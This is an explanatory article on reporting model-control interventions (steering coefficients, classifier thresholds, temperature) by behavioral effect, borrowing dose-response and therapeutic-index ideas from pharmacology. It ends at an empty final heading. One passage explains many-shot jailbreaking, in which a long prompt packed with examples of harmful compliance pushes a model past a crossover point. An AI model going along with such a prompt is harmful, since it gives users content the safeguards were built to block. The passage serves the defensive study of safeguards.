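# Measuring behavioral interventions on language models by their effect instead of their setting

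## What does it mean to measure an intervention by its behavior?

Developers of language models can change how a trained model behaves without retraining it. They can add a vector to its internal activations, filter its inputs and outputs with a classifier, change how randomly it picks words, or rewrite the instructions it receives before each conversation. Most of these controls have a numerical setting, and developers tend to report that setting, such as a coefficient of 2, a threshold of 0.5, or a temperature of 0.7. Measuring an intervention by its behavior means reporting how the model's behavior changed, for example that the share of harmful requests it refuses rose from 60% to 85%.

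The same steering coefficient can barely change one model and make another incoherent, so a reader who knows only the coefficient cannot tell how much it changed the model's behavior. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) steered two models toward valuing security over self-direction and had another language model score the coherence of their answers from 0 to 100. At coefficient 3, Llama-3.1-8B scored 90.3, slightly below its unsteered 92.9. Qwen3-14B scored 25.0 at the same coefficient, on the edge of the band that the scoring guide reserves for incoherent text. Its score had already dropped from 83.5 to 45.7 at coefficient 2, which the researchers did not test on Llama.

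*Persona Dosing* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) says that a steering coefficient has "no intrinsic behavioral meaning". The coefficient is a knob unit, which is the number or level at which someone has set a control. A refusal rate or a coherence score is a behavior unit, which measures what the model or the system around it does. Problems arise when people read a knob unit as if it were a behavior unit.

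### The four controls

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it carries a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. To build a steering vector, a developer typically records the stream on texts that show a behavior and on texts that don't, then subtracts the second set's average from the first's. While the model generates text, the developer's code adds a multiple of that vector to the stream at a chosen layer. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write this as h ← h + αv, where h is the stream, v the steering vector and α the steering coefficient. A coefficient of 2 adds the vector twice, and −1 subtracts it once. The same coefficient changes the stream more, relative to the stream's length,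 when v is longer or h is shorter. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) covers layers of a vision-language model where the steering vectors have lengths of 33 to 59 and the stream has average lengths of 244 to 391, so a coefficient of 1 would add a vector about a seventh as long as the stream.

A safety classifier is a separate model that takes in a piece of text and returns a score. OpenAI's moderation models, for instance, return a score between 0 and 1 for each category of harm. A developer might set a threshold that blocks any text scoring 0.5 or above. The threshold doesn't change what the language model writes, only which texts get through, so the behavior to measure is the whole system's. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 affects only the texts that score between those two values, which could be a large share of the traffic or none of it.

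Temperature acts at the last step, when the model picks the next token. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one. Temperature divides the logits before that happens:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i and T is the temperature. Suppose there are only two candidate tokens, with logits 2 and 1. The token with logit 2 has a probability of 88% at temperature 0.5, 73% at temperature 1, and 62% at temperature 2. Division by zero is undefined, so by convention temperature 0 means always choosing the token with the highest logit, as *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) explains.

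The system prompt is text that a developer places ahead of the conversation, and it has no numerical strength setting. Liscio and colleagues tried a range of coefficients for their steering methods but had no comparable number to vary for their prompts. Developers can still write graded versions, such as "take care with medical questions" and "never answer medical questions", and most people would agree on which is stronger. But that ranking doesn't show how much stronger it is. Writing "be 70% cautious" does not help much either, since the digits enter the model as tokens like any others.

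### Units for behavior

Probability is the simplest measure. If a model refuses 20 of 100 test prompts, its measured probability of refusal is 0.20. This is an estimate, and with 100 prompts, a true rate from about 13% to 29% would fit the count reasonably well. For some behaviors, a developer can instead read the probability of the relevant tokens directly from the softmax. The two methods can disagree. Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out that steering may raise the probability of a concept's tokens but leave them too rare to appear in sampled text, so a count shows no change.

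The log-odds of a behavior are the natural logarithm of the probability that it occurs divided by the probability that it does not. A refusal probability of 0.20 gives ln(0.20 / 0.80) = −1.39, a probability of 0.50 gives 0, and 0.80 gives +1.39. Going from 20% to 50% and from 50% to 80% are equal steps of 1.39. Unlike percentages, log-odds have no floor or ceiling, so they are convenient for behaviors that are very rare or nearly universal.

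The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), converts log-odds back into a probability, so log-odds of −1.39 become a probability of 0.20. When only two answers are possible, the log-odds of one against the other are the difference between their logits. The logits 2 and 1 from the temperature example differ by 1, and the logistic function of 1 is 0.73, the same probability that softmax gave. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, scores behavior this way, by comparing the logits of an answer that shows the behavior and an answer that does not. Statisticians often use "logit" for the log-odds themselves, but in neural-network work it usually means the raw score, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) notes.

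All of these measures follow one behavior at a time, while KL divergence compares two whole probability distributions. It averages the logarithm of the ratio of each outcome's probability under the first distribution to its probability under the second, weighting each outcome by its probability under the first. With natural logarithms, the result is in nats. Suppose the original model refuses half the time and the modified model refuses 20% of the time. Weighted by the original model, the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.2) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.8), or 0.22 nats. Weighted by the modified model, it is 0.19 nats, so a report has to state which model supplies the weights. A modified model that refuses 80% of the time would give the same values, because KL divergence measures how far a distribution has moved, not whether it moved the intended way. This makes it suitable for measuring disruption. Raj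 used it this way to find random vectors that disturbed unrelated prompts about as much as a real steering vector did, and found that they hardly changed the target behavior.

Many behaviors, such as flattery, have no convenient token to look up, so researchers use a judge, which is a model or person that scores outputs under a written rubric. Taimeskhanov and colleagues asked a judge model whether a concept was present, yes or no, and averaged the labels into a probability. Raj used a scale from 0 to 4, and Jin and colleagues used one from 0 to 100. Models that behave very differently can have the same mean trait score. Three answers that score 70, 50 and 30 for flattery have a mean of 50, and so do two answers that score 100 and 0. The rubric also limits what a score covers. Liscio and colleagues told their coherence judge to grade only form, so a fluent falsehood could score 95.

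Plotting one of these quantities against the setting of a control gives a dose-response curve, a term from pharmacology. In a made-up example, the refusal rate is 5% at coefficient 0, 20% at 1, 60% at 2 and 65% at 3, so the third step raises it much less than the second. Real curves can also rise and then fall. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes curves on which refusals of unsafe requests peak at coefficients of about 0.3 to 0.5 and then drop to almost zero. Pharmacologists summarize a curve with figures such as the EC50, the dose that gives half the maximal effect, and potency, which describes how small a dose is enough. A curve can also be used in reverse to find the setting that should produce a requested score, as Jin and colleagues do with theirs.

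### Four kinds of consistency

People who say that a setting "works" may be claiming any of several things, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

They may mean that it has a similar effect on every input. There are theoretical reasons to doubt this for steering. In the simplified model that Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyze, the coefficient at which a token's probability peaks depends on the prompt, and they suggest choosing the strength separately for each prompt. Whether effects count as similar also depends on the unit. An intervention that adds exactly 1.39 to the log-odds of refusal on every prompt would raise a 20% chance of refusal to 50% but a 0.1% chance to only 0.4%, a hundredfold difference in percentage points.

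Whether the same coefficient has equally strong effects on different behaviors is a separate question. For example, coefficient 2 on a flattery vector might not increase flattery as much as coefficient 2 on a pessimism vector increases pessimism. Effects can differ even when one vector is used in both directions. Liscio and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B toward self-direction at strength 4 and got a coherence of 91.0. They got 28.5 when they reversed the sign to steer toward security at the same strength.

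The effect of a given setting varies even more between models. Cegin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Want Better Synthetic Data?*, steered Llama 3.1 models at strengths of 1 to 4 and often saw repetition or empty output at the upper end, while Gemma 2 models stayed stable at 100. An updated version of a model is, in practice, a different model. OpenAI, for example, plans to keep upgrading the classifier behind its moderation service and tells developers that policies built on its scores may need recalibration over time.

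Context is the fourth dimension, and the easiest to overlook because the model and the setting both stay the same. A developer may tune a control on multiple-choice questions and then deploy it in chat, or tune it on single replies and deploy it in an agent that calls tools for an hour. Liscio and colleagues found that value steering which looked successful in the first turns of a conversation often faded or reversed a few turns later. In Raj's tests, settings chosen on two-option questions carried over well to free text for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), but for hallucination, steering in either direction left the score slightly above the baseline. A classifier may not score some of the text at all, and changing its threshold has no effect on that text. OpenAI's moderation of tool-calling requests covers the arguments and outputs of tools when they appear in the conversation,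 but not tool names, descriptions or schemas.

A setting can have the same definition in every model and still produce different amounts of behavior, so only measuring the behavior can show whether the effects are equal. A temperature of 2, for example, halves the difference between any two logits in every model. Steering strength can also be defined consistently. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) states it as a fraction of the residual stream's length, so 0.3 is an equally large edit, relative to the stream, at every layer of every model.

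### Why this matters for safety

When researchers compare methods at equal settings, the differences they find can come from how the settings are defined rather than from the methods. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) found that larger models in the Qwen3 family appeared steadily easier to steer when compared using raw coefficients at one fixed setting. People would report such a result as a capability emerging with scale. But the trend was no longer significant after correcting any one of three things: the unit, the way of reading out the effect, or the choice of setting. Some methods don't even share a setting, since one adds a vector and another rotates the activations by an angle. A fair comparison adjusts both methods to produce the same measured behavior and then measures how much each reduces coherence or capability, or else holds that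 reduction equal and measures which method produces more of the behavior.

A setting's effect may also change in deployment, because users supply different inputs from the ones the developer tested. Raj looked for the most effective coefficients that lowered a model's scores by no more than one percentage point on three standard benchmarks, then tested them unchanged on new questions. Of 24 such settings, 23 still shifted the behavior, but only 9 of those also passed the capability check. Raj acknowledges that statistical caution in the check may explain part of the shortfall, and with a limit of three points, 40 of 55 settings passed both checks. Because the coefficients stayed the same, a developer who had recorded only those would not have seen any change.

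Outsiders may also have to judge a safeguard from a description of it. Suppose a company states that it runs a safety classifier at a threshold of 0.5. An auditor can confirm that the configuration file contains 0.5 without learning how much harmful material gets through. The company could also swap the classifier, and the statement would still be literally true. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* reports that the new model's scores were calibrated to reflect how likely content was to match a category, so a cutoff tuned on the older scores might well have produced different error rates on the new ones. An auditor could test a claim that named the behavior, the inputs, the model version and the context. For example, the company could claim that the system blocks 95% of a specified set of weapons requests and 1% of ordinary chemistry questions,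 in chat and in tool calls, with the classifier version in service on a given date. The claim should also include the threshold, because someone would need it to reproduce the result.

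## What shape is the response to a steering coefficient?

As a steering coefficient rises, the frequency of the target behavior usually follows an S-shaped curve. It increases slowly at first, then quickly, then hardly at all once nearly every output shows the behavior. In log-odds, the curve is close to a straight line. Both descriptions fail at large coefficients, where the output no longer depends on the prompt. The evidence comes from theorems about a simplified language model, a formula fitted to real models' answers, and studies that summarize the response with a single slope.

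### A simplified language model

Taimeskhanov and colleagues (ICML 2026) began with a model simple enough to solve exactly. Its vocabulary consists of equal-sized groups called concepts, which in their example are lowercase, uppercase and Greek letters. Every context (the text so far) contains tokens of only one concept, although the next token may come from another. A token's probability depends only on whether the context shares its concept, and is higher when it does. So "b" has the same probability after "aab" as after "cca", and a lower one after "ABB".

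The network stores one vector h for each context and multiplies it by a matrix to get the logits. It has no attention or other layers. The researchers assume perfect training, so the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in its training data. They acknowledge that real contexts mix concepts and that abstract concepts rarely match a fixed set of words, but the simplification lets them study the coefficient on its own.

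They build the steering vector in the usual way, as a difference of means, here between contexts of the target concept and an equal number of other contexts. Adding α times this vector multiplies each token's probability by an exponential factor and then rescales the results so that they sum to one:

p_α(z) = p(z) · exp(α · M(z)) / Σ p(z′) · exp(α · M(z′))

Here p(z) is the unsteered probability of token z, and M(z) measures how strongly the token is associated with the target concept. M(z) is the token's average log-probability after the target contexts minus its average after the other contexts. It is positive for every token of the target concept and zero or negative for every other token. M compares one token's probability across two sets of contexts, so it is not the log-odds of a behavior, although the paper calls it a log-odds.

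### From single words to a concept

Suppose a developer steers a model toward joy, and only three next tokens are possible after a prompt: "table" with M = −1, "glad" with M = 1, and "ecstatic" with M = 2. These values and the starting probabilities are made up, and the other numbers are calculated from the formula.

| Coefficient | "table" | "glad" | "ecstatic" | Either joy word | Log-odds of a joy word |
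|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 10% | −2.20 |
| 1 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 49% | −0.04 |
| 2 | 9% | 50% | 41% | 91% | 2.30 |
| 3 | 0.8% | 31% | 69% | 99% | 4.87 |
| 4 | 0.05% | 14% | 86% | 99.95% | 7.65 |

The probability of "glad" peaks and then falls, even though "glad" is a joy word. A token's probability rises while its M is above the average M of the model's current output, and falls once its M is below that average. Increasing the coefficient raises the average, which passes the M of "glad" at a coefficient of about 1.7 but never passes that of "ecstatic", the highest of all. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, in their model, tokens with the highest M rise throughout, tokens with the lowest M fall throughout, and every other token has a single peak. Tokens outside the target concept peak at lower coefficients than tokens inside it. A researcher who tracked only "glad"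 might therefore conclude that steering had started to backfire at coefficient 3, when joy words as a whole were still becoming more likely.

In this model, the probability of the whole target concept never falls as the coefficient increases. Its log-odds equal their starting value plus a term that grows with the coefficient, so the probability follows a logistic, or sigmoid, curve. The paper writes the curve with tanh, which has the same S shape because tanh(x) is twice the logistic function of 2x, minus one.

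But the added term need not be proportional to the coefficient. It grows at a rate equal to the average M of the concept's words minus the average M of all other words, and both averages shift as steering changes which words are likely. In the table, the log-odds rise by 2.16 in the first step and 2.78 in the last, because "ecstatic" gradually replaces "glad" as the typical joy word. If a concept contains none of the tokens with the highest or lowest M, its probability goes to zero under strong steering in either direction, so enough steering toward or away from joy could remove words about mathematics.

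Steering also has a cost, which the researchers measure by cross-entropy. This is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next, so higher values mean worse prediction. For coefficients near zero, they prove that

increase in cross-entropy ≈ ½ · (average variance of M) · α²

The increase in cross-entropy has no term proportional to α because a perfectly trained model already has the lowest cross-entropy it can reach, and any curve is flat at its minimum. In the joy example, a coefficient of 0.1 raises cross-entropy by about 0.002 nats and the log-odds of a joy word by about 0.21. A coefficient of 0.2 raises them by about 0.009 nats and 0.42. Doubling a small coefficient doubles the change in log-odds and roughly quadruples the increase in cross-entropy, so slight steering causes a small but nonzero increase.

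### What happens at large coefficients

Real transformers include a normalization step, missing from the simplified model, that rescales the residual stream to a standard size before each layer's computations and again before the logits. For this case, Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that as the coefficient grows, the logits settle at fixed values that are the same for every prompt, and the cross-entropy levels off. This happens because the added vector becomes much larger than everything else in the stream. Later layers cannot counteract it, since they read a rescaled stream and so can add only a limited amount. After the final rescaling, only the direction of the steering vector is left to determine the logits.

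The S-shaped curve may not hold at large coefficients in a real transformer. There, the target concept ends up with whatever share its words have in that fixed distribution, which could be less than its share at a moderate coefficient. This may be one reason some measured curves rise and then fall, like the refusal curves in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*.

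### Tests on eleven models

The researchers tested their predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to Qwen3-8B, including versions of GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama 2 and Mistral. They steered toward twelve concepts, such as joy, evil, lying and mathematics. For each concept, Gemma 3 12B wrote 500 texts that expressed it. The 500 comparison texts were either on the opposite concept or generated from an empty prompt by the model to be steered.

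The predictions about tokens and cross-entropy held up well. Of the tokens that were most likely at a coefficient of 200, most rose in probability and then fell, while a few kept rising. When early layers were steered, though, the dominant tokens were often unrelated to the concept. Cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text formed a U shape around zero in every model and then leveled off.

The evidence for the sigmoid is weaker. At each coefficient, the researchers sampled 32 completions for each of twelve prompts and had Gemma 3 12B judge whether the concept was present. They describe the prediction as "more often true than false". Curves from early layers were erratic, Llama 2 was less consistent than other models, and the curves for lying were less clean than those for joy. In some cases a hyphen or a period became the most likely next token, so the text degenerated into punctuation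 and the concept score stopped following the sigmoid.

When researchers steered Gemma 3 1B toward evil, the curve rose, dipped and rose again. The first rise came largely from the judge wrongly counting words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. Most of that rise disappeared after the researchers gave the judge examples of related words that should not count.

The original instructions also told the judge to accept any word linked to the concept, so text that made no sense could score near 100%. These curves measure how often a concept appears, and a developer would need a separate measure to know whether the output was still usable.

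### Steering and examples in one formula

Developers can also change behavior by putting examples of it in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, describe both methods with one formula. They treat the model as if it were weighing two hypotheses, that a target persona applies and that it does not. In Bayesian statistics, the log-odds of a hypothesis equal its prior log-odds plus a term for the evidence. Bigelow and colleagues argue that steering changes the prior and that examples add evidence:

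log-odds of the behavior = a·m + b + γ·N^k

Here m is the steering coefficient, N is the number of examples, and b is the log-odds with no steering and no examples. The constants a and γ set how strongly steering and examples act. The exponent k is below 1, so each further example adds less than the one before. (The paper writes k as 1 − α, where α is not the steering coefficient.)

The steering term is based on the assumptions that a concept corresponds to a direction in the residual stream and that the log-odds depend linearly on how far the stream extends along it. Adding m times that direction then shifts the log-odds by the same amount on every prompt. For the examples, the formula uses a power law in N with diminishing returns, because earlier work on long prompts had found that pattern. Simple Bayesian reasoning would instead make the evidence proportional to N.

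The simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues gives the same steering term for a yes/no question. With only two possible tokens, the log-odds rise by exactly M(yes) − M(no) for each unit of the coefficient. When many words can express a concept, the rate changes with the coefficient, as in the joy example. A constant effect per unit is therefore easier to justify for yes/no answers than for free text.

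Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on yes/no questions that asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether a statement was something it would say. They used the logits to compute the probability of the answer that matched a persona. The five personas included psychopathy, narcissism and moral nihilism. The prompts contained between 0 and 128 examples, and they averaged the results for each setting over 100 random sequences of examples.

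The four constants were fitted on some steering coefficients and used to predict the results for others. The predictions correlated with the measured probabilities at r = 0.98, averaged over the five personas. The correlation was also 0.98 for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-70B, and 0.97 for Gemma 2 9B. It was lower, at 0.87, for traits that Llama-3.1-8B already tended to show, such as an interest in science.

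The test that produced these high correlations was fairly easy. Many of the averages lie on a plateau near 100%, where almost any S-shaped curve would fit. Most of the held-out coefficients also had fitted coefficients on either side, so predicting them was largely interpolation. The fit supports the formula more than the Bayesian interpretation, because an ordinary logistic regression with the same terms would make identical predictions.

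### Why behavior can flip suddenly

The formula also predicts the crossover point, which is the number of examples at which the persona becomes more likely than not. There the log-odds are zero, so

N* = (−(a·m + b) / γ)^(1/k)

Predicting the crossover point is a harder test, because it concerns the steep part of the curve instead of the plateaus. The predicted and observed crossover points correlated at r = 0.97 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.97 for Gemma 2 9B and 0.91 for Qwen2.5-7B.

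The crossover shows how many examples a given amount of steering replaces or cancels. With the made-up values a = 2, b = −4, γ = 1 and k = 0.5, the persona takes over after 16 examples when there is no steering. Steering toward the persona with a coefficient of 1 lowers that number to 4, and steering away from it with a coefficient of −1 raises it to 36. One unit of steering therefore replaces 12 examples in one direction and cancels 20 in the other. The two numbers differ because later examples add less evidence than earlier ones.

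A small change in the coefficient changes the probability most near the crossover. With the same constants and 16 examples, raising the coefficient from −0.5 to 0.5 takes the log-odds from −1 to 1 and the probability from 27% to 73%. With no examples, the same increase takes the log-odds from −5 to −3 and the probability from only 0.7% to 4.7%. The increase adds 2 to the log-odds both times, but the logistic curve is steep around 50% and nearly flat close to 0%.

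This matters for an attack called many-shot jailbreaking, in which someone fills a long prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests. A developer who tests only short prompts may see very low rates and not know how close the crossover is. In the case above, an unsteered model shows the persona 1.8% of the time with no examples and needs 16 examples to reach the crossover. A model steered at −1 shows it 0.2% of the time with no examples and needs 36.

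The formula works only over a limited range of coefficients. For Llama-3.1-8B, the response was S-shaped between about −3 and 3 for psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the two nihilist personas. Outside these ranges, the probability drifted toward 50% (chance on a yes/no question), even when the prompt contained many examples of the persona. This fits the proof that very strong steering makes the output independent of the prompt.

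Steering also had no clear effect on some models, such as Phi-4-mini, and where it worked, it usually worked in only one or a few layers. Part of the problem may be the assumption that the steering direction is straight. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) estimated distances along the curved surface where a model's activations lie and found that many were much longer than the straight line between the same two points.

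### What a straight line leaves out

Many studies report a slope instead of the full response curve. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, steered 14 models toward five moral concerns (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) and measured the effect with a questionnaire scored from 1 to 5. For each concern, they tested seven strengths, from −0.20 to 0.20 of the residual stream's average length, and fitted a straight line to the results. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the slope was 0.239 points per unit of the coefficient for care and only 0.041 for authority.

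In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern, the line had an R² of at least 0.90, meaning that it accounted for at least 90% of the variation in the scores. But for each combination, Yu and colleagues had chosen to steer the layer with the steepest slope among those whose R² was at least 0.90. The result therefore shows only that nearly every combination has some layer with a roughly straight response, not that the response is straight in general.

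The range of relative strengths was also narrow. The overall slope for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 1.42 points per unit of relative strength, so going from −0.20 to 0.20 would change a score by about 0.57 points on a scale that spans 4. Any smooth curve looks almost straight over a short enough range. The logistic curve, for instance, stays within two percentage points of a straight line between 27% and 73%.

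Even over a wide range, a high R² does not rule out a sigmoid. Suppose the true response were a logistic curve running from 5% to 95%, and a researcher measured it at seven points spaced like those of Yu and colleagues. A straight line fitted to those points would still have an R² of 0.97. Its slope would be about 17 percentage points per unit of log-odds, while the true slope would be 25 in the middle and less than 5 at either end. A developer who relied on the line would underestimate the effect of a small change in the coefficient in the middle of the range and overestimate it near the ends.

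A slope also leaves out where the behavior starts and where it levels off, so a line extended far enough will predict probabilities above 100%. Researchers can keep this information by fitting a curve with four parameters, for its floor, ceiling, midpoint and steepness.

A slope also doesn't measure side effects, so comparing slopes alone can favor the more damaging method. Yu and colleagues also steered with features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many parts, only a few of which are active at once. These features gave a steeper slope than the ordinary steering vectors in 17 of 20 comparisons. But at the ends of the tested range, they lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, by about 3.4 percentage points, while the ordinary vector lowered it by at most 0.6.

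A straight line makes more sense when the behavior is measured in log-odds, which both theories predict will rise in proportion to the steering coefficient. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) follow Tan and colleagues (2024) in defining steerability as a slope. They plot the difference between the logits of the desired and undesired answers against the coefficient, average it over the test questions, and fit a line. With two possible answers, that difference is the log-odds.

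Across six models and 38 datasets, Bhattarai and Alhanai found that they could partly predict this slope from the activations used to build the vector. They divided the squared distance between the average activations for desired and undesired answers by the variation within the two groups. This ratio correlated with steerability at r = 0.76, so a developer could roughly estimate which vectors will work before testing them. However, all of the study's tests used multiple-choice questions, and slopes can vary widely between inputs even when the average is known. Even in log-odds, the response is linear only until it starts to break down, so anyone who reports a slope should also give the range of coefficients used to measure it.

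## What do potency, efficacy and a usable range mean for a model control?

Potency is how small a setting can be and still produce a given effect, and efficacy is the largest effect any setting can produce. The usable range is the set of settings that change the behavior without unacceptable loss of capability or coherence. Pharmacologists developed these ideas for drugs, and they call the usable range the therapeutic window. The ideas also help with steering vectors, because the same vector can need a much smaller coefficient in an agent than in chat, and because many coefficients that change a behavior also damage the model's abilities.

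### The Hill equation

Pharmacologists usually describe the effect of a drug with the Hill equation:

E = Emax · cⁿ / (EC50ⁿ + cⁿ)

Here E is the effect at dose c, Emax is the maximal effect, and EC50 is the dose that produces half of Emax. The Hill coefficient n sets how steep the curve is. Raising the effect from 10% to 90% of its maximum takes an 81-fold increase in dose when n = 1, but only a threefold increase when n = 4.

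The equation dates to 1910, when the physiologist A. V. Hill used it to analyze how hemoglobin binds oxygen (Aronson, 2019, *When I Use a Word... A V Hill and concentration-effect curves*). It has a theoretical basis in enzyme chemistry when n is 1. For larger n, scientists have mostly used it because it fits their data (Stephan, 2026, *Sharpness Characterizes Hill Functions*).

Many systems respond a little even at a dose of zero, so researchers add a floor and get the four-parameter logistic curve:

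R = floor + (ceiling − floor) / (1 + (EC50 / c)ⁿ)

*BIGL*, a paper on drug combinations, explains that this is the Hill curve stretched and shifted to match the units of the measurement. Suppose a steering vector raises a model's refusal rate from a floor of 5% to a ceiling of 85%. Half of the maximal effect is a rise of 40 percentage points, so the EC50 is the coefficient that gives a refusal rate of 45%, not 50%.

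The Hill equation can also be written in log-odds. If p is the share of the maximal effect, then

ln(p / (1 − p)) = n · (ln c − ln EC50)

For a drug, the log-odds therefore rise linearly with the logarithm of the dose. The theories of steering predict that the log-odds rise linearly with the coefficient itself. Doubling a drug's dose from 1 to 2 changes the log-odds as much as doubling it from 2 to 4, but raising a steering coefficient from 2 to 4 should change them twice as much as raising it from 1 to 2. A developer should fit both curves to the steering data to see which fits better.

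### Potency, efficacy and parallel curves

Merck Manuals' *Dose-Response Relationships* defines potency as the location of the dose-response curve along the dose axis and maximal efficacy as the greatest attainable response. Aronson illustrates the difference with a family of salts that make tissue contract. The hexyl salt is more potent than the ethyl salt because it produces the same effects at lower concentrations, but both can produce the full contraction. The heptyl, octyl and nonyl salts have lower efficacy because they can't produce the full contraction at any concentration. Similarly, a developer can compensate for a steering vector's low potency by using a larger coefficient, but this can't raise the vector's maximum effect.

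An EC50 describes a drug in a particular system, not the drug alone. *Affinity vs. potency and their constants Kd and Ki* (2026), from the Brazilian pharmacology society SBFTE, calls the EC50 a descriptive parameter, not a constant. In tissues with many spare receptors, meaning more than a full response requires, a strong drug can reach half of its effect while occupying far fewer than half of the receptors.

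Pharmacologists therefore state potency relative to a standard tested in the same system. *Protocol to Assess the Biological Activity of Insulin Glargine, Insulin Lispro* calculates relative potency by dividing the standard's EC50 by the sample's EC50 and multiplying by 100. A sample with half the standard's EC50 has a relative potency of 200%.

A single percentage can describe the difference only if the curves are parallel, meaning they have the same floor, ceiling and steepness. Suppose the standard has an EC50 of 4 and n = 1, and the sample has an EC50 of 2 and n = 2. At half the maximal effect, the sample's relative potency is 200%. At 90% of the maximal effect, it is 600%, because the standard needs a dose of 36 and the sample needs 6. At 10%, it is 67%, so the sample is less potent than the standard.

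Laboratories test for parallelism before they report a relative potency. In *The First WHO International Standard for Harmonizing the Biological Activity of Bevacizumab*, which concerns a cancer drug, analysts had to show that a sample's ceiling, floor and slope were equivalent to the standard's. How close they must be is a matter of judgment. In *Development of an In Vitro Test Method*, which concerns a vaccine component, the ratio of the slopes had to be between 0.67 and 1.50 and the ratio of the ceilings between 0.50 and 2.00.

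### Weighing benefit against harm

Pharmacologists call a dose-response curve graded if it measures "How much?" and quantal if it measures "Yes or no?", in the words of StatPearls' *ED50* (2024). A mean flattery score is graded, and the share of prompts that a model refuses is quantal. If a model always picks its most likely next token, it gives one answer to each prompt at each coefficient, and each prompt may have a threshold at which that answer becomes a refusal. A gentle slope in the refusal rate then means that the thresholds differ widely between prompts, not that the model's response to any single prompt changes gradually.

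For quantal effects, the ED50 is the dose that works in half of the population, and the TD50 is the dose that is toxic to half. The therapeutic index is their ratio, TD50/ED50. StatPearls lists warfarin and lithium as drugs with a low index, which need close monitoring, and penicillin as one with a very high index. *Therapeutic index* (Holt, 2023) reports that most drugs have an index of 100 or more. Some researchers instead divide the highest tolerated dose by the lowest effective one. *Precision Dosing Priority Criteria* reports that the cutoff for a narrow index under this definition is usually 2 or 3.

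Both doses in the ratio can be defined by their effects on behavior. *The Novel Positive Allosteric Modulator of the GABAB Receptor, KK-92A* compared the dose at which a compound slowed rats' movement with the dose at which it reduced their lever-pressing for alcohol. The ratio of the two ED50s was 8.64. A developer could calculate a similar index for a steering vector by dividing the coefficient at which half of the answers become incoherent by the EC50 for the target behavior. Doubling the vector's length halves both coefficients and leaves the index unchanged, so the index is easier to compare between models than either coefficient.

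The therapeutic index doesn't account for how steep the curves are. Suppose the ED50 is 1 and the TD50 is 10, so the index is 10, and both curves follow the Hill equation with the same n. If n is 1, the dose that benefits 90% of people harms 47% of them. If n is 4, it harms fewer than 0.1%. JoVE's *dose response curve conventional versus nonmonotonic* describes a stricter comparison, between the dose that works in 99% of the population and the dose that kills 1%.

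### The same vector in chat and in an agent

Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, measured whole response curves for steering vectors that changed how often a model refused requests. Pinto built the vectors from chat data and tested each one in two contexts. In the chat context, the model received only the task. In the agent context, it received the same task inside a ReAct scaffold, in which a model alternates between written reasoning and tool calls. The tools were dummies that always returned the same results.

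Each test used the same 200 prompts in both contexts, and Pinto left incoherent answers out of the fitted curves. A case counted only if it had at least five coefficients that spanned at least a fourfold range and lay on both sides of the midpoint in both contexts. Only one of the 25 pairs of curves that Pinto had collected for an earlier study met this rule. The midpoints also had to lie below the coefficient at which random vectors of the same length began to produce a gap between the chat and agent results at least as large as the tested vector's.

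Four of the vectors that increased refusal passed these checks. The last column is calculated from Pinto's midpoints.

| Model | EC50 in chat | EC50 in agent | Shift (95% interval) | Agent EC50 as a share of chat EC50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.84 | 5.85 | +1.013 (0.777 to 1.273) | 121% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.76 | 17.53 | −0.237 (−1.303 to 0.818) | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.01 | 20.64 | −12.368 (−13.726 to −10.876) | 63% |
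| Gemma-3-12B | 2,319.8 | 1,433.7 | −886.066 (−945.445 to −806.491) | 62% |

Llama needed a larger coefficient in the agent than in chat, while Gemma and the larger Qwen model needed a smaller one. As proportions, the shifts for Gemma and Qwen2.5-7B are nearly equal. In absolute terms, Gemma's shift of −886 is about 70 times as large because its coefficients run into the thousands. Pinto also tested vectors that made models refuse less. In both cases that passed the checks, the agent reached half effect at a smaller coefficient than chat did.

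The evidence for an upward shift is thin because it comes from Llama alone. When Pinto refitted the Llama curves without the highest coefficients, the estimate became +1.352, with an interval from −0.034 to 1.587 that just includes zero. The checks also made upward shifts harder to observe than downward ones, so the study can't show how common upward shifts are.

The EC50 may differ between chat and agent because the residual stream has a different length in the two contexts. In the five cases Pinto measured, it was 9% to 14% shorter in the agent, which makes any given coefficient relatively stronger there. That would lower the EC50 in every model, but the EC50 rose in Llama. The scaffold may not be the cause either, because the chat prompt contained an instruction encouraging compliance and the agent prompt did not. Pinto designed an experiment that would have changed only the scaffold's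 format, but did not run it.

### Why testing one coefficient is not enough

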